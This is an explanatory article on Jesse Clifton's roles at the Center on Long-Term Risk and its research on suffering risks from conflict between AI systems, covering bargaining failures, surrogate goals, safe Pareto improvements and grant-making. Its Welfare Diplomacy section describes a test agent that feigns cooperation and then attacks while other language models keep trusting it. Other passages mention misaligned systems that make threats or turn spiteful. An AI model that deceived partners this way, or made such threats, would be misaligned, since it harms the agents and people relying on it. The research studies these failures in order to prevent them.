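# Jesse Clifton's role in suffering-risk research at the Center on Long-Term Risk

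## Why the Center on Long-Term Risk turned to AI conflict, and the posts Clifton held

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London. It belongs to the longtermist wing of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermists give great weight to beings who will live in the far future. CLR's staff work to prevent futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, and since about 2019 they have mainly studied one route to such futures, conflict between advanced AI systems. Jesse Clifton wrote the research agenda for this work while he was a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University. He later headed CLR's research group on the causes of conflict, became Executive Director in 2023 and stepped down in January 2025.

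### Suffering risks and their sources

CLR works on "s-risks", short for suffering risks. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, defines them as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means large compared with all the suffering one expects in the future. DiGiovanni's nearest historical comparison is factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year. An s-risk would be far bigger, because a civilisation that settles space could contain vastly more beings able to suffer. Some of them might be digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether software can suffer.

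According to DiGiovanni, the case for prioritizing s-risks rests on three premises: that people today can predictably influence the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering is among our most important moral duties, and that the best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst outcomes rather than make typical futures slightly better. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which counts against prioritizing them for anyone who expects the future to go very well.

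In the preface to Clifton's agenda, CLR lists three sources of s-risk: malevolence, accident and conflict. Malevolence means that someone with power wants others to suffer, out of hatred or sadism. In an accident, nobody wants the suffering. One example is a "near miss", in which developers try to give an AI system human values and get them slightly but disastrously wrong. In a conflict, suffering is a means to something else. An agent threatens to do what its opponent hates most, the opponent refuses to give in, and the agent carries out the threat.

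DiGiovanni instead uses Tobias Baumann's typology, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation in the same field. It divides s-risks into incidental ones, where suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some goal; agential ones, where an agent causes it deliberately; and natural ones, such as the suffering of wild animals, which a future civilisation might do nothing about. Sadism and executed threats both count as agential. CLR's preface separates them, which matters for choosing a remedy. Better bargaining might satisfy a threatener who gains nothing from the suffering itself, but it would do little to stop someone who wants the suffering for its own sake.

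### From a student group to a research charity

CLR grew out of a student group in Switzerland. In July 2013 it became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Volunteers did all of the first year's work, and FRI spent only $28,422 in 2014, according to CLR's accounts page. Much of the early thinking came from Brian Tomasik, a Microsoft employee who had published essays on suffering online since 2006.

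Most of the ideas that Clifton would later organise date from the next few years, before he joined. In September 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published a paper calling s-risks a neglected priority. Caspar Oesterheld's paper on cooperation between distant agents with correlated decisions followed in August 2017. In February 2018 Baumann published a post on surrogate goals, which are harmless goals that an agent adopts so that threats target them instead of what it really values.

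FRI was one project of its parent organization, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF staff also built up the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries, raised money from professional poker players, and launched a ballot initiative that increased Zurich's development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year. They had also worked on farm animals and wild animals. Around the end of 2018, they began to hand over or close these projects. CLR later dated the end of its non-research projects to 2019, but in *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, from December 2019, EAF still intended to continue the poker fundraising without expanding it, and to keep passing tax-deductible donations to other charities until it found a successor for that service.

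Relations with the rest of the movement also pushed EAF towards research. By EAF's account, people worried about extinction and people worried about s-risks had collaborated little until 2018. EAF asked other groups for feedback and, in response, decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway. In 2019 it agreed on communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, hoping they would make major funders more interested in s-risks. A technical agenda on cooperation between AI systems suited this strategy. Clifton tried to choose questions that were especially important for s-risks but also worthwhile to people with no particular focus on suffering.

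The organisation moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019, to recruit more easily and to be near researchers there and in Oxford. It took its present name on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the word "institute" had seemed grandiose for such a small group. Staff kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. CLR remained a project of EAF until the end of 2021, when it became an independent British charity.

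### The argument for putting conflict first

In its short preface to the agenda, CLR calls s-risks from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of all s-risks, and suggests that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Such values are a natural target because the obvious way to pressure an agent that cares above all about preventing suffering is to threaten to cause some. CLR adds that strategic threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and may become much more damaging with transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the course of civilisation. CLR gives no estimates in the preface and does not show that s-risks from malevolence or accident matter less.

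In the body of the agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) argues that the losses from failed bargaining may rise steeply with the parties' capabilities. He also expects machines to differ from people in ways that affect bargaining. They may be better at making believable commitments, at modifying themselves or building successors, and at modelling one another. These abilities are not good or bad in themselves, since whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable.

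The claim that conflict is tractable draws on the study of war. Clifton starts from the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational parties would fight when fighting is costly. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide. Clifton thinks the last explanation is the weakest and uses an example from Robert Powell to show why.

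Suppose two countries each value a territory at *d*, the first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. Suppose both also trust a war simulator in which the first country wins with the same probability *p*. They can run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. Their expected payoffs become *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each side is better off by *c*, the cost of the war it avoids. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance that the first country wins and a cost of 20 each, the payoffs rise from 40 and 20 to 60 and 40.

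The draw settles who gets the territory without dividing it. But the loser might attack anyway, which is a commitment problem, and the two sides might never agree on *p*, because each has private information. These two problems remain the serious obstacles, and the designers of AI systems could perhaps reduce them.

EAF gave a more practical reason in the discussion under its plans for 2020, when a reader asked what kinds of suffering it had in mind. EAF replied that future technologies are hard to picture in enough detail to plan around particular scenarios, so it preferred measures that should help across many of them, such as research on peaceful bargaining. Another measure it named was making the future less "multipolar", meaning fewer rival powers, since a single dominant actor would have no rivals to fight. Clifton was more cautious about this measure, pointing out that scholars of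 international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest.

How persuasive this case is depends heavily on how much weight one gives to suffering. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no obvious reason to make them suffer, so someone for whom suffering outweighs everything else will see threats and conflict as among the most likely routes to disaster. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly as bad has reason to prefer research aimed directly at indifferent systems, which are a more probable danger. DiGiovanni's argument from neglect is that when few people work on a problem, the best opportunities are probably still open. But he also warns that people with other aims may already be doing the most useful work, in which case the problem is less neglected than it looks.

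### What the agenda covers and what it leaves out

Clifton is the agenda's only named author, though EAF credited its 2019 research workshops with helping to develop it. The questions fall under six headings:

- **Strategy and governance.** How will power be distributed when transformative AI arrives, will attack or defence have the advantage, and what can policy do about either?
- **Credibility.** How might AI systems make commitments that others believe, for instance by letting each other inspect their code?
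- **Peaceful bargaining.** Which strategies avoid destructive conflict and are still attractive to rational agents? Surrogate goals belong here.
- **Contemporary AI.** What can researchers learn from present systems, such as learning agents in games where each player gains by betraying the others?
- **Humans in the loop.** How will people who oversee or operate AI systems behave when those systems bargain?
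- **Foundations of rational agency.** How should agents with limited computing power decide, and should they take account of links between their choices and distant events that they do not cause?

Many subjects that CLR considered very important did not fit. Its plans for 2020 list work against hatred, sadism and other malevolence; whether to advocate rights for sentient digital minds, and how to govern such minds; risks from genetic enhancement; and near misses. They also list metaethics, population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of beings), the moral relevance of artificial consciousness, great power conflict and space governance. The version on CLR's own site, *Our plans for 2020*, adds nontechnical work on strategic threats and broad strategic research on s-risks.

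The agenda was also not binding. CLR described its topics as a menu for researchers and said that what it published and funded would depend largely on their own ideas and motivation. The first page of Clifton's agenda includes a note that CLR's research is broader than the agenda.

### How much the priorities changed

The turn to AI conflict began before Clifton's agenda. In late 2018, Torges and Vollmer wrote in *Our plans for 2019* that EAF would continue its research on decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures such as surrogate goals, and broad strategy. They particularly wanted progress on preventing conflicts that involve AI systems and on understanding approaches to AI alignment. They also listed the lack of a published research agenda among EAF's mistakes of 2018 and promised one for 2019. Clifton then developed the subject into a connected set of technical questions.

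EAF reported that in 2019 it had worked mainly on s-risks from conflict. Besides the agenda, it listed nine papers that it circulated privately and one public post on the subject by Daniel Kokotajlo, a grantee. It admitted that it had fallen short of its goals for written research.

A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* explicitly ranked conflict first and malevolence second, with some room for new areas such as political polarisation. Publications were more mixed than that ranking suggests. Of the ten entries on CLR's list of public research for 2020, five deal with bargaining, commitment or learning between agents. The others include a paper on malevolent actors, Gloor's series on moral anti-realism and three posts by Kokotajlo on AI takeover and forecasting.

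Conflict research made up an even smaller share of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) public work in 2021. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists twelve staff publications, only four of which are clearly about conflict or cooperation between AI systems. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote six, most of them on forecasting. This count understates the work on conflict, because CLR kept much of it internal, but it shows that CLR still did substantial research on other topics. CLR made less progress than planned on malevolence because a key staff member was ill for most of the year.

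For 2022, CLR had three Research Leads, Clifton, Emery Cooper and Kokotajlo, who each set their own priorities. Clifton's group took on conflict and cooperative AI. Cooper and Kokotajlo both planned to study evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that one's own choice is evidence of what similar distant agents choose, which gives one a reason to cooperate with their values. Kokotajlo also continued his forecasting. Cooper worked alone and Kokotajlo had one research assistant, so most of the research staff were in Clifton's group, but he did not direct the whole research programme.

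By 2023 nearly everything CLR reported was about conflict. In his review of that year, Clifton described work on races to make commitments, bargaining methods that leave no party worse off, traits such as spite that might make AI systems prone to conflict, and tests of how language models cooperate. Departures had helped narrow the range of work, including Kokotajlo's move to OpenAI in 2022. A CLR team page from Clifton's directorship lists six of the nine research staff, including Clifton, in the causes of conflict group, but two of the other three listed interests in broad strategy and in subjects such as anthropic reasoning and parallel universes.

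### Clifton's posts

EAF hired Clifton as a part-time researcher in 2019, while he was working on his doctorate. That December, it wrote that its research team lacked a leader with academic experience and management skills, and that it hoped Clifton would take on the role in mid-2020. When it announced its new name in March 2020, it already called him Research Director. It is unclear whether he had started early or CLR was using the title before he took the role.

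Clifton did not lead CLR at first. Jonas Vollmer, who had been Co-Executive Director with Stefan Torges, left in June 2020, and at the end of that year CLR was trying out a "new person" as Director. It moved to shared leadership during 2021, and by early 2022 Clifton was a Research Lead and head of the Causes of Conflict Research Group. In his review of 2023, he wrote that the lead researchers and the Director of Operations had previously run CLR together, and that "this year" it had changed to a single Executive Director, himself. He continued to head the conflict group as Executive Director.

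Some secondary accounts mistakenly date his directorship from 2020, most likely because of his research title. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) could cause the same mistake, because in it his successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, thank him for five years of leadership, which is correct only if counted from the research post. Clifton gave up the directorship in January 2025, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page for 2026 lists him as a trustee.

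## The bargaining research done under the agenda

A fight usually costs both sides something, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. One might expect highly intelligent AI systems to find it. In a 2021 overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton listed five reasons why they might not, beginning with the two obstacles that remained in the territory example:

1. Each side has private information about its strength or its resolve. Either may overrate its chances, or fight to prove that it is serious.
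2. The parties cannot bind themselves to a settlement.
3. One side misreads the other's actions and punishes a betrayal that never happened. Clifton's example is the false alarm of a nuclear launch that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.
4. The parties have made incompatible commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both have sworn not to, they crash.
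5. One side has no interest in finding a deal, or positively wants to harm the other.

The first four causes could lead to catastrophic conflict even between AI systems that faithfully serve their owners. The fifth could come from a failure of alignment, the attempt to give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Clifton acknowledged that some very smart people doubt that these causes make catastrophic conflict likely, but in the overview he mostly assumes that the danger is large enough to matter.

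### Incompatible commitments and beliefs

Several people did the early work, most of which dealt with the first and fourth causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's archived *Priority areas* page gives four examples of multi-agent research under the agenda. Clifton wrote one alone and co-wrote another. The other two are Oesterheld's paper on safe Pareto improvements and Kokotajlo's post on "commitment races", in which each side hurries to commit before the other does.

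Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treated the agents that developers release as moves in a game between the developers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can gain by abandoning alone, and long-running games have many. In one asymmetric version of Chicken, the players could take turns giving way, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5 per round. Or the second player could get its way in twelve rounds out of nineteen, for an average of about 0.9 each. Both schemes are stable and look fair, but an agent built for one will clash with an agent built for the other, which is called the equilibrium selection problem.

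The prior selection problem concerns agents' priors, the probabilities they give to things before seeing the evidence. Suppose, adding illustrative numbers to Clifton's example, that the target of a threat would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is truly committed is above 30%. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 50%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. But the target actually puts it at 20% and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. This could not have happened if both had used the same probability, because the target would have given in above 30% and the threatener would have had no reason to commit below 30%.

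Watching the other agent for longer may not prevent such mistakes. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discussed cases where several explanations fit the same behaviour. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, retold the main example in his AI safety digest, the Alignment Newsletter. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Over repeated rounds, a responder has always rejected offers under $4. It may be building a reputation, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers, and no amount of data from the repeated game will show which. In a final, one-off round, a proposer who assumes the responder was building a reputation will offer $1 and expect it to accept. If the responder has instead committed itself to refusing unfair offers, both get nothing.

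### Agents trained apart

The game of Bach or Stravinsky shows how much agents can lose when their conventions don't match. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Suppose agents trained together always learn to match, so their average payoff is 2.5. If agents trained apart are equally likely to settle on either composer, they match only half the time and the average falls to 1.25, even though each agent learned a sensible convention.

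Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning algorithms run into this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Clifton was the last of the six authors, and Julian Stastny did part of the work as a CLR intern. The researchers pointed out that the version above has an easy answer, a fair coin toss, which every impartial rule would recommend. So they used a lopsided version in which Bach gives the two players 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach gives the higher total, Stravinsky gives the better result for whoever does worse, and a coin toss between them gives the highest product of the two average payoffs. A reasonable principle supports each of these three options, so developers who favour different principles may build agents that cannot agree.

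The experiment used four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid do best by collecting only coins of their own colour. The other two games, the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, played repeatedly, and a new coin game, are bargaining problems. In the new coin game, both players must step on some coins at the same moment, and these coins reward one player more. The other player can make up the difference by taking extra coins alone.

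One of the learning methods was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent adjusts its behaviour while allowing for how the change will affect what its opponent learns next. The other was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a chosen welfare function (a rule for ranking outcomes for the group) and punishes an opponent that departs from it. The researchers then compared pairs of agents trained together with pairs whose members came from separate training runs.

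In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games they did slightly worse if they followed the same welfare function and much worse if they followed different ones. Scores for the new coin game run from 0, a complete failure, to 1, the best result under at least one welfare function. Two tit-for-tat agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. When one maximised the total and the other disliked inequality, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 with the roles reversed. Probably only the first arrangement made one agent take coins that its partner counted as theft. The evidence from LOLA in this game is weaker, because nearly all its agents learned roughly equal sharing and so had little to disagree about.

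As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing its opponent, such an agent checks whether the opponent is merely following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks again from its own set. Making the total-maximising agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, while making only its partner flexible raised it to 0.69. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

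But an agent that accepts either principle can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Each developer therefore has some reason to build the stubborn agent, and if both do, the mismatch returns. Stastny and colleagues proved that, beyond a certain point, a strategy can't be made to work with more kinds of opponent and remain an equilibrium strategy. They assumed that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which real rivals often hide.

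### Agreeing on a model of the dispute

Agents may also disagree about which game they are playing. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposed a way for them to agree on one. Each agent starts with a private model of the situation, including what each outcome is worth to each side, and reports a version of it to the other. If the other's report is too far from its own model, the agent breaks off and acts as it would have without talks. Otherwise the two combine their models, for instance by averaging the payoffs, and apply a rule they both accept, such as playing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

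The right to break off negotiations keeps the agents' reports fairly honest, because a big lie would end the talks. But two honest agents whose models differ widely will also fail to agree.

In Clifton's toy version, two agents play Chicken with slightly wrong estimates of the payoffs. By default, each plays its part in the equilibrium that looks best by its own estimate. The errors are independent, so a quarter of the time each concludes that the other should swerve, and they crash. Clifton ran 1,000 simulations in which the agents could distort their reports by different amounts, to look for levels of distortion that neither developer would want to change. He demonstrated that the incentives to lie can be managed in a very simple setting, where developers train their agents for exactly the situations they will meet.

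He also explained how the procedure could backfire. Even with a shared model, rational players fight in some games, and the model may be wrong. If both sides underestimate the chance of a false alarm, they may agree to keep nuclear weapons on a sensitive trigger. Training agents to write down payoffs and maximise them might also encourage them to do so elsewhere, which many safety researchers consider dangerous. Developers would also have to agree to use the procedure and agree on which rule to apply at the end.

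### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a similar idea independently.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes her values so that she cares even more about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice responds as she would have to the death threat, so she may still pay. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

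For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice's values have really changed, and threatening the sphere must be about as attractive to him as threatening her life. If it is less attractive, he may punish her for the change by targeting what she originally valued. If it is more attractive, she will face more extortion. The new goal must also not interfere with her other goals when nobody is making threats, which is why Baumann chose something that almost never occurs. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identified private information as a key obstacle, because neither party will know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

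Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in their 2021 work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them and cannot even assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. An SPI is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would. In the territory example, the simulated war becomes an SPI if each country tells its representative to use it wherever the two would otherwise have fought. Neither country has to predict whether war would have come, but each has to see that the other has changed its instructions.

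Clifton's main contribution came in a later paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). It examines whether players who do have probabilities, and who maximise their expected payoff, would choose to use SPIs. They might refuse, because a player known to accept a fallback could lose bargaining power.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield and insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

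The proposed solution is a program that can renegotiate. It reads the other program's code and checks whether that program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their default plans. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. Here both might specify the third slot as the replacement for any clash.

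DiGiovanni and colleagues proved two main results. First, each player will choose a program that renegotiates if players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and if they prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way. Second, under similar assumptions, each player will accept improvements at least up to the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player. A player gives up nothing by accepting it, because no efficient deal would have given that player less.

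For any game in which the players' interests partly conflict, there are beliefs under which they get only the guaranteed minimum. In the meeting example, they would get 1 each, although an efficient deal would give one of them 3. Still, for someone worried about s-risks, the guaranteed minimum matters much more than the lost gains, because it rules out the worst failures of bargaining.

The guarantee can fail if some players punish renegotiation, if programs cannot read each other's code accurately, or if a powerful player declines to take part. In his review of 2023, Clifton reported progress on when SPIs can prevent catastrophic conflict, but CLR had published little of it. The group was also asking how surrogate goals could be both credible to threateners and "counterfactual", meaning that AI systems would not have adopted them anyway. One idea was to make them credible by monitoring computing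 power. CLR researchers had also begun a project with Oesterheld and Filip Sondej to implement surrogate goals in language models. It led to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which Clifton co-wrote.

### Spite, advice for overseers and Welfare Diplomacy

CLR also studied how AI systems might come to want to harm others. Clifton's overview drew on theories of how spite evolved in humans. Harming others can deter them from misbehaving, show that one will accept losses to win a dispute, improve one's position relative to rivals, or benefit one's own group at another's expense. Training AI systems in competition with one another might create similar pressures. By 2023 CLR had published a post on making AI systems less likely to be spiteful. CLR hoped that developers who failed to align a system fully could still influence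 its character enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

CLR meant to put its practical conclusions in a manual for the people who oversee the training of advanced AI. Its staff were developing material for the manual in 2022. At the end of 2023, Clifton thought the staff knew enough to write basic recommendations and planned to draft them within months. They would cover how to implement SPIs and how to leave difficult bargaining questions to wiser successors.

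The group's best-known test of language models from this period is *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Clifton supervised the project with Alan Chan of the Mila institute in Montreal. In the ordinary game, one player can gain only at the expense of others. In the new version, players earn points each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can score well by disarming, but a player without military units can easily lose supply centres to others.

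Games between copies of GPT-4 produced the highest welfare. Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but several weaker models did not. The researchers then added an exploiter, which played like GPT-4 until the others had few units left or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest, and disarmed near the end to collect points. Even one exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had started attacking. Each condition had only five games, and the exploitation tests had only one game per set of exploiters, so the exact scores are uncertain. These models are also long out of date. But the result illustrates why cooperative agents need to be able to resist defectors as well as trust partners.

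### Why not leave it to better AI?

A natural objection to all this research is that more capable AI systems will do it better. People with aligned, highly intelligent assistants could work out how to make the next systems cooperate, so the priority now should be to align the assistants. Clifton accepted part of this in his overview. He agreed that superintelligent agents would often find ways to cooperate, since cooperation is useful for most goals, and that people with such assistants would be better placed to improve it. But he gave five reasons to start early:

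- Alignment may fail early on, and then there will be no trustworthy assistants to ask. It would still matter whether the misaligned systems make threats or enjoy causing harm.
- Even aligned systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors, and people could already have locked in behaviour that makes it insoluble.
- Developers under competitive pressure may jump straight to very capable systems, without a series of weaker helpers.
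- Events may move so fast that even capable successors have little time to think.
- Knowing the limits of cooperation would help people decide what kind of future to aim for, for example whether a world with many rival powers could last.

Stefan Torges reached a similar conclusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021). He argued that developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that succeed them, and that developers could build either compatible systems or a single joint system.

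Clifton's first two replies are the strongest. An agent that has already made a rash commitment may be unable to undo it, however clever it later becomes. But these replies support a narrower programme than the whole agenda, because they are reasons to prevent early, irreversible mistakes and not necessarily to work out the best bargaining method in advance. CLR's plan for the manual moved in this direction, since the manual would have advised overseers to defer the hardest questions.

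### How other researchers received the work

The work attracted some outside interest. Shah summarised several of Clifton's posts in his newsletter. Stastny and colleagues presented their paper at two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the SPI paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues appeared at AAMAS, a major conference on multi-agent systems. But in its 2022 fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that its main public sequence of posts that year, on when technical work to reduce AI conflict makes a difference, "didn't get much engagement".

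The same appeal included testimonials. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad somebody was doing CLR's job and thought it had occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognise. He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends. Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy said he had learned a lot from CLR's research, and Kokotajlo said the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation happened there. Kokotajlo had worked at CLR until that year, and CLR chose the testimonials, so Soares's reservations deserve more weight than the praise.

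Outsiders could judge only part of the work. CLR wrote that it had not shared "a significant majority" of the conflict group's 2022 research with its intended readers, though it had sent some internal documents to individual researchers. A year later, Clifton wrote that CLR had built up "a lot of research debt" and that in 2024 it would prioritize turning its internal progress into shareable work.

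## Researchers, grants and the Cooperative AI Foundation

CLR kept much of its research private partly because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. The same caution limited its recruiting. In 2022 CLR wrote that it had few tools for outreach. It had been in individual contact with more than 150 people that year, and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable to its community. Most of the researchers it hired in these years had first spent a few months on its summer fellowship.

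### From fellowship to staff

The first fellowship ran for three months in 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All 11 people accepted, though two deferred to 2021. CLR credited the programme with at least four hires and two grants.

CLR hired six people for research that year. Julian Stastny and Alex Lyzhov, both full-time researchers, and Maxime Riché, a research engineer, worked with Clifton on the experiments with separately trained agents. The other two full-time researchers were Emery Cooper, who mainly studied evidential cooperation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who mainly studied AI forecasting. Jia Yuan Loke became a part-time research assistant, helped with operations, and wrote case studies of self-governance as a way to reduce risks from technology. Stastny, Lyzhov, Cooper and Loke had been fellows. In its annual reviews, CLR credits the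 hiring to the organization as a whole, so it is unclear how much Clifton influenced the choices.

Fourteen fellows came in 2021, nine in 2022 and ten in each of the next two years. Some worked with Clifton without joining the staff. Alan Chan, a 2022 fellow, supervised *Welfare Diplomacy* with him, and Hannah Erlebach, a 2023 fellow, was one of its main authors.

By the end of 2022, Clifton's group had six other members. A Center on Long-Term Risk team page from his directorship describes their interests:

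- Anthony DiGiovanni built formal models of how cooperation between AI agents might fail, including models in which the agents can read each other's code.
- Nicolas Macé, previously a theoretical physicist, studied the mechanisms behind cooperation and conflict.
- Mia Taylor designed and modelled ways to limit the harm that conflict does.
- Stastny worked on cooperation between AI systems, on alignment research aimed at s-risks, and on broad strategy.
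- Riché provided technical support on deep learning and built quantitative models.
- Anni Leskelä was interested in the philosophy of simulations, AI policy and the evolution of suffering.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Taylor were also former fellows. Outside the group, Cooper spent most of 2022 working on what evidential cooperation implies for choosing between causes. Tristan Cook, a fellow from 2021, modelled how quickly donors should spend money on AI risk and how likely a civilisation from Earth is to meet aliens. The second model had some bearing on conflict, because CLR wanted to know whether there would be aliens for such a civilisation to come into conflict with.

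### Growth and a shortfall

For 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk budgeted $994,000 and expected to employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff. For 2021 it budgeted $1.83 million and expected to employ 13.7. By early 2022 it had about 14, and it planned to spend 236,000 Swiss francs a month, or roughly $3.1 million a year. It attributed the rise in costs since it left Berlin mainly to London salaries.

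CLR ran short of money in late 2022, which it attributed only to "recent events". It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together stretched its reserves to six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000, enough for nine months, to give it time to seek a grant from a large institution. With $2.17 million, it could have covered a year and reversed some of the cuts.

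### The CLR Fund

CLR also paid for research by people outside its staff. Its parent organization, the Effective Altruism Foundation, announced a grant fund for this purpose in November 2018 in *Launching the EAF Fund*. The fund was later renamed the CLR Fund. Its first managers were Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer, who approved grants by simple majority.

Clifton posted the EAF Fund's first call for applications in July 2019, with about $800,000 available. It invited work on topics close to those in the agenda he published that December: surrogate goals, agents that can inspect each other's code, technologies that make threats more believable, and how people will behave in strategic dealings with AI systems. But he was not one of the people who decided on grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists the managers responsible for each of 46 grants from 2018 to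 2026, and Clifton is not among them. In 2021 Cooper, Stefan Torges, Tobias Baumann and Chi Nguyen took over from the original three managers.

The fund made six grants in 2019, worth $221,306 in total. The table groups these and the next two years' grants by subject. Its amounts include later top-ups, so the 2019 row is slightly above that total.

| First funded | Conflict, bargaining and cooperation | Other subjects |
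|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A model of AI races, $20,000 | Arif Ahmed's work on decision theory, $81,503; a degree for a move into AI governance, $65,397; wild-animal welfare, $39,200; a model of when actions are urgent, $12,147; help choosing an economics PhD topic, $5,000 |
| 2020 | Johannes Treutlein's computer science degree, $144,579; DiGiovanni's statistics degree, $83,343 | Kaj Sotala's work on models of the mind, $50,083; wild-animal suffering, $47,409; Rory Svarc's economics degree, $28,528 |
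| 2021 | Michael Wellman's project at the University of Michigan, $251,060; Caspar Oesterheld's doctoral studies, $100,000; Nisan Stiennon's theory of cooperation, $81,000; Samuel Martin's work on multi-agent risks, $78,165 | Career support for three people, $20,593 |

By this sorting, conflict and cooperation received about a tenth of the money in 2019, nearly two-thirds in 2020 and almost all of it in 2021. The boundaries are rough. Ahmed's subject falls under the last heading of Clifton's agenda, and counting it would raise the 2019 share to almost half. A scholarship also funds a person's time more than a particular result. Treutlein, for example, planned to study learning in groups of agents, as the agenda proposed, but did not intend to make s-risks a main focus.

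The managers had doubts about some of these projects. The team modelling AI races had asked for $75,000, but one outside reviewer doubted that anyone could yet learn much about such races from this kind of model. The managers gave $20,000, mainly as an investment in the applicants. They disagreed about the Michigan grant, the largest. Wellman simulates agents playing a complicated game and estimates the payoffs from the results, and he proposed extending this method to bargaining. The managers hoped that his publications would draw other machine learning researchers to bargaining problems and that his tools would help them work on solutions. They concluded that the grant was "a bet worth taking".

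The grants did not stay concentrated on conflict. The larger ones in 2022 included $85,144 for a master's degree in computer science and £43,000 for a project on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon. Later grants for safe Pareto improvements were small, such as $15,277 in 2023 to release Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching.

### CERR's larger grants

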